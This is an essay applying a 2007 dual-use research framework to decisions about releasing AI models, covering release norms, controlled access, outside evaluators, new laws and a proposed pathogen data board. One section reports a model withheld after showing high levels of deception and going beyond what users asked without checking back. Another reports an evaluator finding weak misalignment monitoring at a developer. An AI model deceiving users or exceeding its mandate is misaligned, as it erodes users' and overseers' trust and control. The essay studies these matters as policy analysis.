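One objection is that fake news is too mild a harm to be classed with smallpox. The usual reply is that a harm's moral importance depends on its size, not its mechanism. Resnik had already criticized definitions that cover only certain microbes and chemicals. Mass-produced disinformation could do great harm by making it harder for people across a whole society to find out what is true, and so to run their own lives and vote sensibly.

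That reply justifies the label but not censorship. Miller and Selgelid's case for censorship rested mainly on the right to life. Anyone who wants to suppress a text generator needs a different argument, because the harm is mostly to autonomy and democracy. It would be hard to defend publishing an AI discovery that was certain to wreck a political system, but the facts in that case are stipulated, as they are for Miller and Selgelid's imaginary microbe. The effect of a real text generator on an election is much harder to establish.

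The web of prevention is probably the more useful import. It directs attention to three stages:

- Before dissemination, researchers and funders can decide not to pursue a dangerous project, and ethics committees can review it.
- At dissemination, developers can limit what they release, when and to whom.
- After dissemination, other people can reduce the damage, for example by detecting machine-written text or teaching readers to check sources. The harm from a released polio virus would similarly depend on how many people had been vaccinated.

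The argument over GPT-2 was almost entirely about the middle stage, though each stage has weaknesses. Professional codes, for example, are a popular early-stage measure, but McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill found in 2018 that technology professionals who had just read the Association for Computing Machinery's code responded to ethical scenarios no differently from those who hadn't.

Limits on release fail when somebody else can make the same thing. In August 2019, two master's students at Brown University rebuilt the largest version of GPT-2 and put it online before OpenAI had released its own, to show that a malicious group could do the same. OpenAI later restricted access to GPT-3, a more capable successor, and outside developers released an open alternative, GPT-J, that rivalled it on some tasks. The physicist Leo Szilard faced the same problem in the 1930s. While he was debating whether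 to publish his work on the nuclear chain reaction, scientists in France published a similar discovery.

Miller and Selgelid's third option, sharing a result only with vetted researchers, has the same weakness. It can keep a model's weights from people who would misuse them, but it can't stop a skilled outsider from training a similar model. The Grover team tried a version of this option for a few months, giving the larger model's weights to researchers who asked by email.

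### Two attempts at a definition for AI

Kaffee, Arora and colleagues (2023), in *Thorny Roses*, came closer to the 2007 paper, citing Resnik's reply to it and Forge's note on the definition of dual use, though not the paper itself. They wanted a definition that researchers could use in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language.

They began with a survey, which they advertised on Twitter, Reddit and mailing lists between April and June 2022. Of the 256 people who started it, 48 finished. Most of the 48 worked in universities, and nearly all were in Europe or North America. 77% thought dual use was somewhat or very important to their research, but only 46% said they thought about it often or always. When asked how they prevented misuse of their work, the largest share (31.8%) said they did nothing, and another 22.7% said they tried to choose tasks that seemed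 hard to misuse. Only 37.5% felt positive about their institutions' support.

With so few answers, these figures can't tell us much about the field as a whole. People who care about misuse were also more likely to finish a survey about it, so the true level of concern may well be lower. (One respondent who did finish wrote "Please don't ruin science.")

Kaffee and colleagues defined dual use as the malicious reuse of research artefacts, such as code, data and models, whose makers meant no harm. They excluded accidental harms, such as a translation system reproducing gender stereotypes, and projects whose main purpose they considered harmful, such as predicting whether offenders will commit new crimes. They then wrote a checklist of eight questions for researchers, including whether anyone could use the work for surveillance, military purposes, oppression or manipulation, and whether an ethics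 board has reviewed it.

This changes the meaning of "dual use" to cover only the harmful part, which leaves out the benefits that created Miller and Selgelid's dilemma. The definition also has no threshold. Almost any language model could help someone spread disinformation, so most researchers would have to answer yes to that question, even though Kaffee and colleagues cited Resnik's warning against definitions that are too broad. The checklist may still be worth having because it makes people who do nothing about misuse think about it for a few minutes, but they can't use it to decide which projects to stop.

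In *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*, Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023) adapted for generative AI the seven categories that the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity used to identify dual-use research of concern. Those categories largely overlap with the experiments of concern that Miller and Selgelid adopted. Making a biological agent more harmful became making disinformation more persuasive or cyberattacks more effective. Disrupting immunity became outpacing defences such as fact-checking and watermarks, which are hidden signals that identify machine-written text. They replaced resistance to treatment, or the ability to escape detection, with digital systems whose behaviour is hard to predict, detect or control.

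Grinbaum and Adomaitis also answered an objection to comparing AI with dangerous microbes. Such microbes usually exist in nature, whereas people build AI systems, so the risks might seem to have different origins. Grinbaum and Adomaitis replied that the altered H5N1 viruses had not existed in nature either until scientists made them. This is a good answer, because being artificial does not make a virus safer.

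A more serious problem is that the rewritten categories no longer single out particular research. The biological list is useful because most biology isn't on it, and a committee can ask whether a particular experiment would make a vaccine ineffective. The AI versions mostly describe what large language models in general can do. Grinbaum and Adomaitis accepted this and proposed classifying all powerful generative AI research as dual-use research of concern. They thought the classification would have symbolic value because it would make politicians more aware of how much the technology could change society. It may do so, but reviewers who had to examine all of this research would need some other way to decide what to examine first.

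The US policy category also depends heavily on public research grants. Private companies pay for most large language models, so the threat of losing a grant would not affect them much. This is a problem for anyone copying the US rules, but less so for Miller and Selgelid, whose regulatory options covered companies as well as universities.

### When publication helps attackers more

Shevlane and Dafoe found that the GPT-2 debate relied on lessons from computer security, and asked whether those lessons hold for AI. Publishing research can help people misuse it, but it can also help others defend themselves. Which effect is larger depends on the field.

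Publication helps attackers to the extent that it adds to what they could already do. Some attackers would have made the discovery themselves, and others could not use it even if they read about it. Publication makes the most difference to those in between, in what Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone".

Suppose 100 groups would like to misuse a new text generator. Five can build it without help, another 15 could build it after reading a paper about it, and 50 more could only run a finished model. Publishing the paper alone adds 15 potential attackers, and releasing the weights as well adds 65 in total. Secrecy would do little to stop the five most capable groups, but it would still hinder the other 65. The Brown students' release mattered because they could rebuild the model, and putting their copy online gave it to everyone who could only run one.

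Publication helps defenders if it tells them something new, enough people then work on a solution, a solution exists, and that solution can reach everyone who needs it. Software flaws usually meet these conditions. A programmer can often write a fix within weeks, and automatic updates can install it on millions of computers. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw anyway. Publishing the flaw therefore often makes sense once the software maker has had time to fix it.

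AI misuse is often harder to fix because it exploits ordinary social habits. Shevlane and Dafoe describe criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive's voice over the telephone. The criminals exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which is useful and can't be patched. Software that detects artificial voices might help, but someone would have to monitor private calls, and the software would sometimes flag real people. Detectors can also miss fakes. When the Grover team filtered out the fake articles that a detector could recognise, the remaining ones were harder to detect unless the detector was trained on many of them.

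Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make security worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They left out other benefits of publication, such as scientific progress, so their conclusion is only one part of deciding whether to publish. It also describes the typical case, and some cases differ. Some AI misuse has an easy technical fix, and large internet companies may be better placed than most attackers to discover a new technique themselves.

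Their criticism applies to people who assumed that openness helps defenders because it does in computer security, which Miller and Selgelid never assumed. They wanted to withhold the method for making their imaginary microbe until a vaccine or treatment was widely available, to give defenders time. This rule is harder to apply to AI because there may be no clear point at which people have learned to distrust a familiar voice.

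Shevlane and Dafoe disagree with the students at Brown, who thought partial secrecy was futile because others could replicate the work. They think researchers should ignore the possibility that another group will publish anyway and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. Otherwise every group can excuse itself by pointing to the others. This is a sound argument for a shared norm, but a laboratory that holds back a model while its competitors publish loses the benefits of publishing and may prevent very little harm, which is why Szilard needed the French scientists to cooperate.

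### Whether AI is too general for the framing

Trusilo and Danks (2024), in *Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility*, argued that existing accounts of responsibility for dual-use technology don't necessarily work for AI. They were concerned with civilian systems that people use in war and other conflicts. An aircraft engine can carry a missile, but it can't also design the missile, interpret data from several sensors and coordinate the attack. AI can contribute to all of these tasks, so it multiplies the effect of other technologies. Trusilo and Danks suggested calling AI "omni-use".

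Trusilo and Danks gave the example of a demonstration by Palantir, which sells software to armed forces. Palantir had adapted an open language model from the research group EleutherAI into a battlefield assistant that proposed courses of action. Trusilo and Danks saw no evidence that EleutherAI had designed the model for war.

They probably exaggerated how new this is. They compared AI with flight, lasers and combustion engines, but electricity and computers also improved almost every other technology. Brundage and colleagues predicted that criminals would adopt AI as they had adopted electricity, software and computer networks. Still, a technology doesn't have to be unprecedented to fit poorly into a framework built around particular experiments.

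Trusilo and Danks's objection applies only partly to the 2007 paper. They used "dual-use" to mean civilian and military, a contrast Miller and Selgelid had already rejected as a way to define the moral problem. The objection about generality does apply, because Miller and Selgelid's division into first-tier and second-tier research assumes that a reviewer can name the harm and then ask how much more work it would take to cause it. A general model could contribute to hundreds of harms, some needing almost no further work and others a great deal. The same model might be first-tier for writing fake reviews and second-tier for planning a military operation. Whittlestone and Ovadya had made the related point that risks are hard to assess early when researchers are developing capabilities with many uses. A reviewer could still apply the tiers to one use at a time, but would no longer have a single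 answer for the whole model.

Trusilo and Danks are closer to Miller and Selgelid on responsibility than they suggest. They held that developers are responsible for "reasonably foreseeable" uses of their systems, including unintended ones. Someone who throws a rock at a person's head can't escape blame by refusing to think about where it will land. This counts against any account that judges developers only by their good intentions, but Miller and Selgelid's 2007 paper doesn't do that. Its well-meaning researcher faces a dilemma because good intentions don't settle the matter.

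But foreseeability alone gives developers little guidance. If everyone knows that people can use AI for almost anything, almost every misuse is foreseeable in a general way, and every developer is partly responsible for it. Trusilo and Danks therefore argued that developers could reduce their responsibility by taking precautions. They recommended monitoring for misuse and hiding a watermark in a model's weights, so that investigators who obtained a copy could trace it to its developer.

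They also proposed giving the system to novices, such as college students, and experts, such as experienced military commanders, and comparing what each group could do with it. If the system enabled the students to plan a competent attack, the developer would know that it had increased the number of people able to cause harm. Such a test would supply some of the evidence that Miller and Selgelid's calculation lacked, since it measures what a model adds to a person's abilities. It would not show how many people want to use those abilities to hurt someone.

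## Who decides what AI research is released

Nobody has general authority over the release of AI research. Researchers, conferences, companies, outside evaluators and governments each make some of the decisions, and Miller and Selgelid's five options provide a way to compare them. Miller and Selgelid did not apply the options to AI in 2007, so matching the options to today's decision-makers is an interpretation, and some decision-makers fit only loosely.

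Who decides also depends on what is being released. A paper explains how to do something, while a trained model does it for anyone who can run the model. A safety report describes a model's dangers and the precautions its developer has taken. The debate in biology was mostly about papers, but AI laws so far deal mainly with models and safety reports. A university researcher who wants to publish an AI paper seldom needs permission from anyone except an editor or a conference.

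### Researchers and conferences

In 2019 AI was close to the first option, the autonomy of the individual scientist. Researchers expected one another to share their work openly, and Crootof (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms*, found that only a few of the many new ethical guidelines for AI acknowledged that limited release might sometimes be right. Informal norms still affected some decisions. Connor Leahy, a programmer who had independently reproduced the withheld version of GPT-2, planned to publish it but decided not to, to help establish norms for responsible release. The students at Brown chose to publish, and a single release is enough to defeat a norm of restraint.

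The Partnership on AI, which brings together organisations with different stakes in the technology, tried to make publication norms more definite. Its white paper makes six recommendations to individual researchers, research leaders, and conferences and journals. The Partnership wanted these groups to coordinate because they can easily undermine one another. For example, a team might withhold its training data as a precaution, and a conference that requires authors to publish their data might then reject the paper.

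The Partnership also described ways to release work gradually. A group can announce a date in advance, wait until it has found ways to reduce the harm, or wait until another group is about to publish something similar. It encouraged organisations to review risky work internally before publication and to provide a quick route for low-risk work so that researchers don't avoid the process.

An organisation could exaggerate a danger to protect its intellectual property. In response to this "pretext problem", Crootof argues that researchers can say what a system does and why they are withholding it, so that others can criticise weak reasons. This should work when outsiders can judge the reasons, but it works less well when the evidence is too dangerous to publish.

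Advice may not change much anyway, as McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill's 2018 experiment with a professional ethics code suggests.

Conferences have more influence, because AI researchers build their careers on conference papers. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the most prestigious, began asking authors to discuss the broader impact of their work, and it later gave ethics reviewers a larger role. Shevlane's doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, draws on 42 interviews with members of the AI research community between 2019 and 2021. It found, however, that organisers regarded rejection on ethical grounds as very harsh and usually asked for revisions instead. They also had to rely heavily on authors to imagine the effects of their work, because conferences don't collect evidence of what people do with a technique after publication. And because authors often post their papers online when they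 submit them, a rejection may come too late to keep the work secret.

### Companies and controlled access

Shevlane judged that industrial laboratories had more control over publication than anyone else in the field. One interviewee imagined a company telling its researchers, "I'm paying you $200,000 a year, this is the least you can do". Miller and Selgelid's system of institutional control likewise lets companies decide what their scientists publish.

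A company can also let people use a model without releasing its weights. OpenAI kept GPT-3's weights on its own servers, and users sent text to the model over the internet and received its output. Outside developers needed OpenAI's approval before launching a product built on GPT-3. OpenAI prohibited political applications and automated posting on social media, among other uses. It also built software to screen for misuse, since the model was producing about 4.5 billion words a day by March 2021.

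This is a version of the third option, and Shevlane thinks it gave OpenAI much better control than staged release. With GPT-2, OpenAI could decide only which size of model to release and when, and a smaller model is generally worse at good and bad tasks alike. With GPT-3, it could allow some uses, forbid others, and withdraw the model if something went wrong. In 2021, for example, OpenAI found through its monitoring that some players of AI Dungeon, a text-based game that ran on GPT-3, were generating sexually explicit stories about children, and it asked the game's makers to add a filter.

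Monitoring is less effective when misuse depends on context. Liam Porr, an undergraduate at Berkeley, had no access to GPT-3, so he asked a doctoral student to run his prompts. For two weeks he posted roughly one self-help article a day as if a person had written it, and one reached the top of the forum Hacker News. OpenAI didn't intervene, and Porr stopped when he chose to. The articles were harmless in themselves, so OpenAI could not have known from the text that he was deceiving his readers.

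Controlled access also works only until users can switch to a comparable open model, and the company that controls access earns money from the uses it is supposed to police.

Companies sometimes decide against their immediate commercial interest. In September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what users had asked without checking back. A company's own tests can therefore stop a launch, but this was not quite a dual-use decision, because OpenAI's stated worry was the model's own behaviour, not what a secondary user might do with it.

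An earlier delay fits the dual-use framing better. In August, OpenAI paused parts of the work on its Astra model. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described the pause as possibly the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber risk.

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's 2025 safety framework also allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This is understandable, since holding back achieves less when a similar system is already available. But if every developer had such a clause, the least careful one could lower the standard for all of them.

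### Evaluators who see more than the public

Outsiders can't easily check a company's judgement when the company also decides which evidence to publish. METR, which evaluates AI systems, has been trying to provide such a check. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of its models causing catastrophic harm by acting against their developers' intentions was low. They worked from the company's internal report, which included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version.

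Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models had limited capabilities, not because of its safeguards or training. The withheld examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

Limited disclosure worked here much as Miller and Selgelid hoped. The public did not see the examples but learned that they weakened the company's case. Readers still had to take METR's word for this, and Anthropic had the right to redact or veto METR's review. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR says it changed none of its own conclusions during Anthropic's review. If Anthropic had vetoed METR's review, readers might never have heard of it.

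The terms have since improved. On October 15 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk team, and Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on the missing material. METR again agreed that catastrophic risks were low, but it thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a similar arrangement with METR and three other organisations, including rules on conflicts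 of interest and publication.

METR still can't stop a release. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argued that METR has too few staff, too little independence and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and Gyges pointed out that an accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place in banks, but those supervisors are backed by a regulator's powers. Gyges wrote in September, before the new terms took effect, which make it harder for Anthropic to hide criticism but don't oblige it to act on any.

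### Auditors, disclosure laws and courts

Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). The audits start in 2028. Under a voluntary White House accord, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026).

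Miller and Selgelid proposed an independent authority that could stop a publication and would include security experts with access to classified information. Neither the Illinois law nor the White House accord matches this. The Illinois law comes closer because developers can't opt out of the audit, but it requires an annual audit, not a decision about each release. The White House accord is less independent, because the companies hire the auditors themselves, and less binding, because they made the commitment voluntarily.

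New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, mainly requires disclosure. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). A first violation can cost up to $1 million, at most 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue.

The act resembles institutional and governmental control, because the state requires safety rules while the company largely decides what to release under them. Such laws can leave much of the control with the company. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a framework explaining how its practices met similar new laws in California and the European Union, but it kept its own older framework as the basis for defining and managing the most serious risks.

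A draft federal bill, which Anthropic had been circulating confidentially in Congress before Politico published it in October 2026, would go further. It would let the government block a model, but only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026). Miller and Selgelid also expected a censor to show that a particular result was highly dangerous, but requiring the danger to be imminent makes the test much stricter. Even the mousepox paper would probably not have been banned under it. A court would be independent of both the company and the agency, but it could consider only the cases and evidence that the government brought.

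Safety advocates thought the bill was weaker than the main one already before Congress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thought it was stronger in some ways but not clearly better than passing no bill, because it would override so much state law. Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording on state laws.

### A board for pathogen data

The proposal in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke et al., February 2026) comes closer to the independent authority. It would restrict access to some newly created data about viruses before developers can train AI models on it. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues argue that computing power and code are now widely available, while biological data is costly and takes expertise to produce.

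There is some evidence that the data makes a difference. The developers of Evo 2, an AI model trained on genomes, excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants, from its training data, and the model did poorly on tasks involving human viruses. When other researchers, including some of Bloomfield's co-authors, trained it further on human viruses, it got better at predicting which variants of the Covid-19 virus would escape immunity. Their result also shows that a developer's precaution is easy to undo if anyone can download the missing data.

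Bloomfield and colleagues sort data into five levels. Level 0 covers the vast majority of biological data and has no restrictions. Level 1 covers the sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect eukaryotes, and data providers would log who used them. Levels 2 and 3 cover data from which a model could learn traits such as which species a virus infects or how easily it spreads. Level 4 covers data on variants that spread more easily, cause worse disease or evade immunity better than known natural strains, from virus families likely to cause human pandemics. At the top two levels, researchers would bring their code to a secure computing facility and take away only results that someone had checked.

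Under Bloomfield and colleagues' proposal, the lead researcher would classify the data before collecting it, and an institutional or regional committee would review the classification. A new Pathogen Data Board, with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics, would write the rules and review the more worrying kinds of experiment itself. Researchers would get a decision by a guaranteed deadline, which the proposal doesn't specify, and could appeal to an independent body. The proposal includes these protections because NIH committees that control access to human genetic data can take months to decide, and scientists have little or no way to appeal.

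Bloomfield and colleagues want the rules to cover privately funded scientists too, because much research on pathogens and biological AI happens outside the institutions that existing US policy covers. They therefore want Congress to legislate. If Congress is slow to act, they want agencies such as the NIH to write the first version, though it would presumably leave out many privately funded scientists.

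The board would have much of the independence that Miller and Selgelid wanted, since Bloomfield and colleagues propose an arbiter "neither adversarial to scientists nor made up of their patrons". It would control data rather than papers, although a paper about a virus often contains the data. The proposal would also lift restrictions on data about any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. This could avoid some of the trouble over H5N1, when the people monitoring the virus needed the withheld details.

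Bloomfield and colleagues criticise existing US policy for asking scientists what they can "reasonably anticipate", but they define their own levels with almost the same phrase. They expect the board to replace that wording with specific virus families, data types and quantities. They also acknowledge that they would have to revise the levels if models could learn dangerous traits from sequences alone.

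### One model under all five options

Suppose a university group has trained a model that finds unknown flaws in widely used software, and wants to publish its training method and put the model online. Software makers could use the model to repair their products, and criminals could use it to break into them. Such models exist. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, Astra can find such flaws in many strongly defended systems and work out attacks on its own, given suitable tools and access.

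| Option | Who decides | What they know | What biases them | If a rival publishes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Individual autonomy | The group, and editors for the paper | How well the model works, but little about likely attackers | Credit, careers and a habit of openness | The group has less reason to wait and probably publishes |
| 2. Institutional control | A university committee approves the project; the group and editors decide on publication | The committee knows the plan but not yet the results | The university's reputation and income, and the group's wish to publish | The committee has no say, so the group probably publishes |
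| 3. Institutional and governmental control | As in option 2, but a licensing body may decide who can have the model | The licensing body also knows who is applying | Officials may fear blame for misuse more than for delayed repairs | The paper appears, but licences might still limit who gets the group's model |
| 4. Independent authority | The authority, for both the paper and the model | Test results and classified information about attackers | Caution, and members' professional loyalties | The authority can reconsider whether secrecy still helps |
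| 5. Governmental control | A government agency | Much the same as the authority | Security services may want to exploit the flaws themselves | The agency can keep the ban, but can't bind a foreign rival |

Under the first three options, the group and its editors decide whether to publish the paper. If a company had built the same model, the company would decide under options 2 and 3, because Miller and Selgelid gave universities more freedom. Editors are a weaker check than they were in biology, since the group can put its model online without asking an editor.

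Licensing is harder to apply to AI than to biology. In biology it covers equipment such as DNA synthesisers, which is separate from the research result, but a trained model is both a result and a tool. Under option 3, the group can release the model freely if regulators treat it as a result, but everyone who downloads it needs a licence if they treat it as a tool. In the second case, option 3 restricts dissemination, which it does not do in biology.

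The authority's main advantage is its access to classified information. If criminals already have a similar tool, secrecy protects few people and software makers need the model quickly. A delay is more useful if criminals don't have one. The university group can't easily tell whether they do. A government agency might know, but it might also prefer to leave some flaws unrepaired so that the government's intelligence services could use them.

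If a rival has published only a paper, releasing the group's model would still give the tool to people who couldn't build one. If the rival has released an equally good model, withholding the group's version achieves little. An authority could take into account what the rival has released, but it would need to decide quickly. The Partnership on AI warns that a competitor may use one organisation's delay to launch a similar system before anyone has found ways to reduce the harm.

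Whoever decides could also look for a third option. The group could run the model itself, report each flaw to the software's maker, and publish its results before its training method. Someone can usually repair each flaw, unlike in the case of faked voices, but repairs don't remove the model's general ability to find more, so the group would still have to decide whether to release the model. A university may also lack the staff to run a monitored service like OpenAI's. In the United States today, the group would probably make the release decision itself, because the New York and Illinois laws are aimed at large developers.
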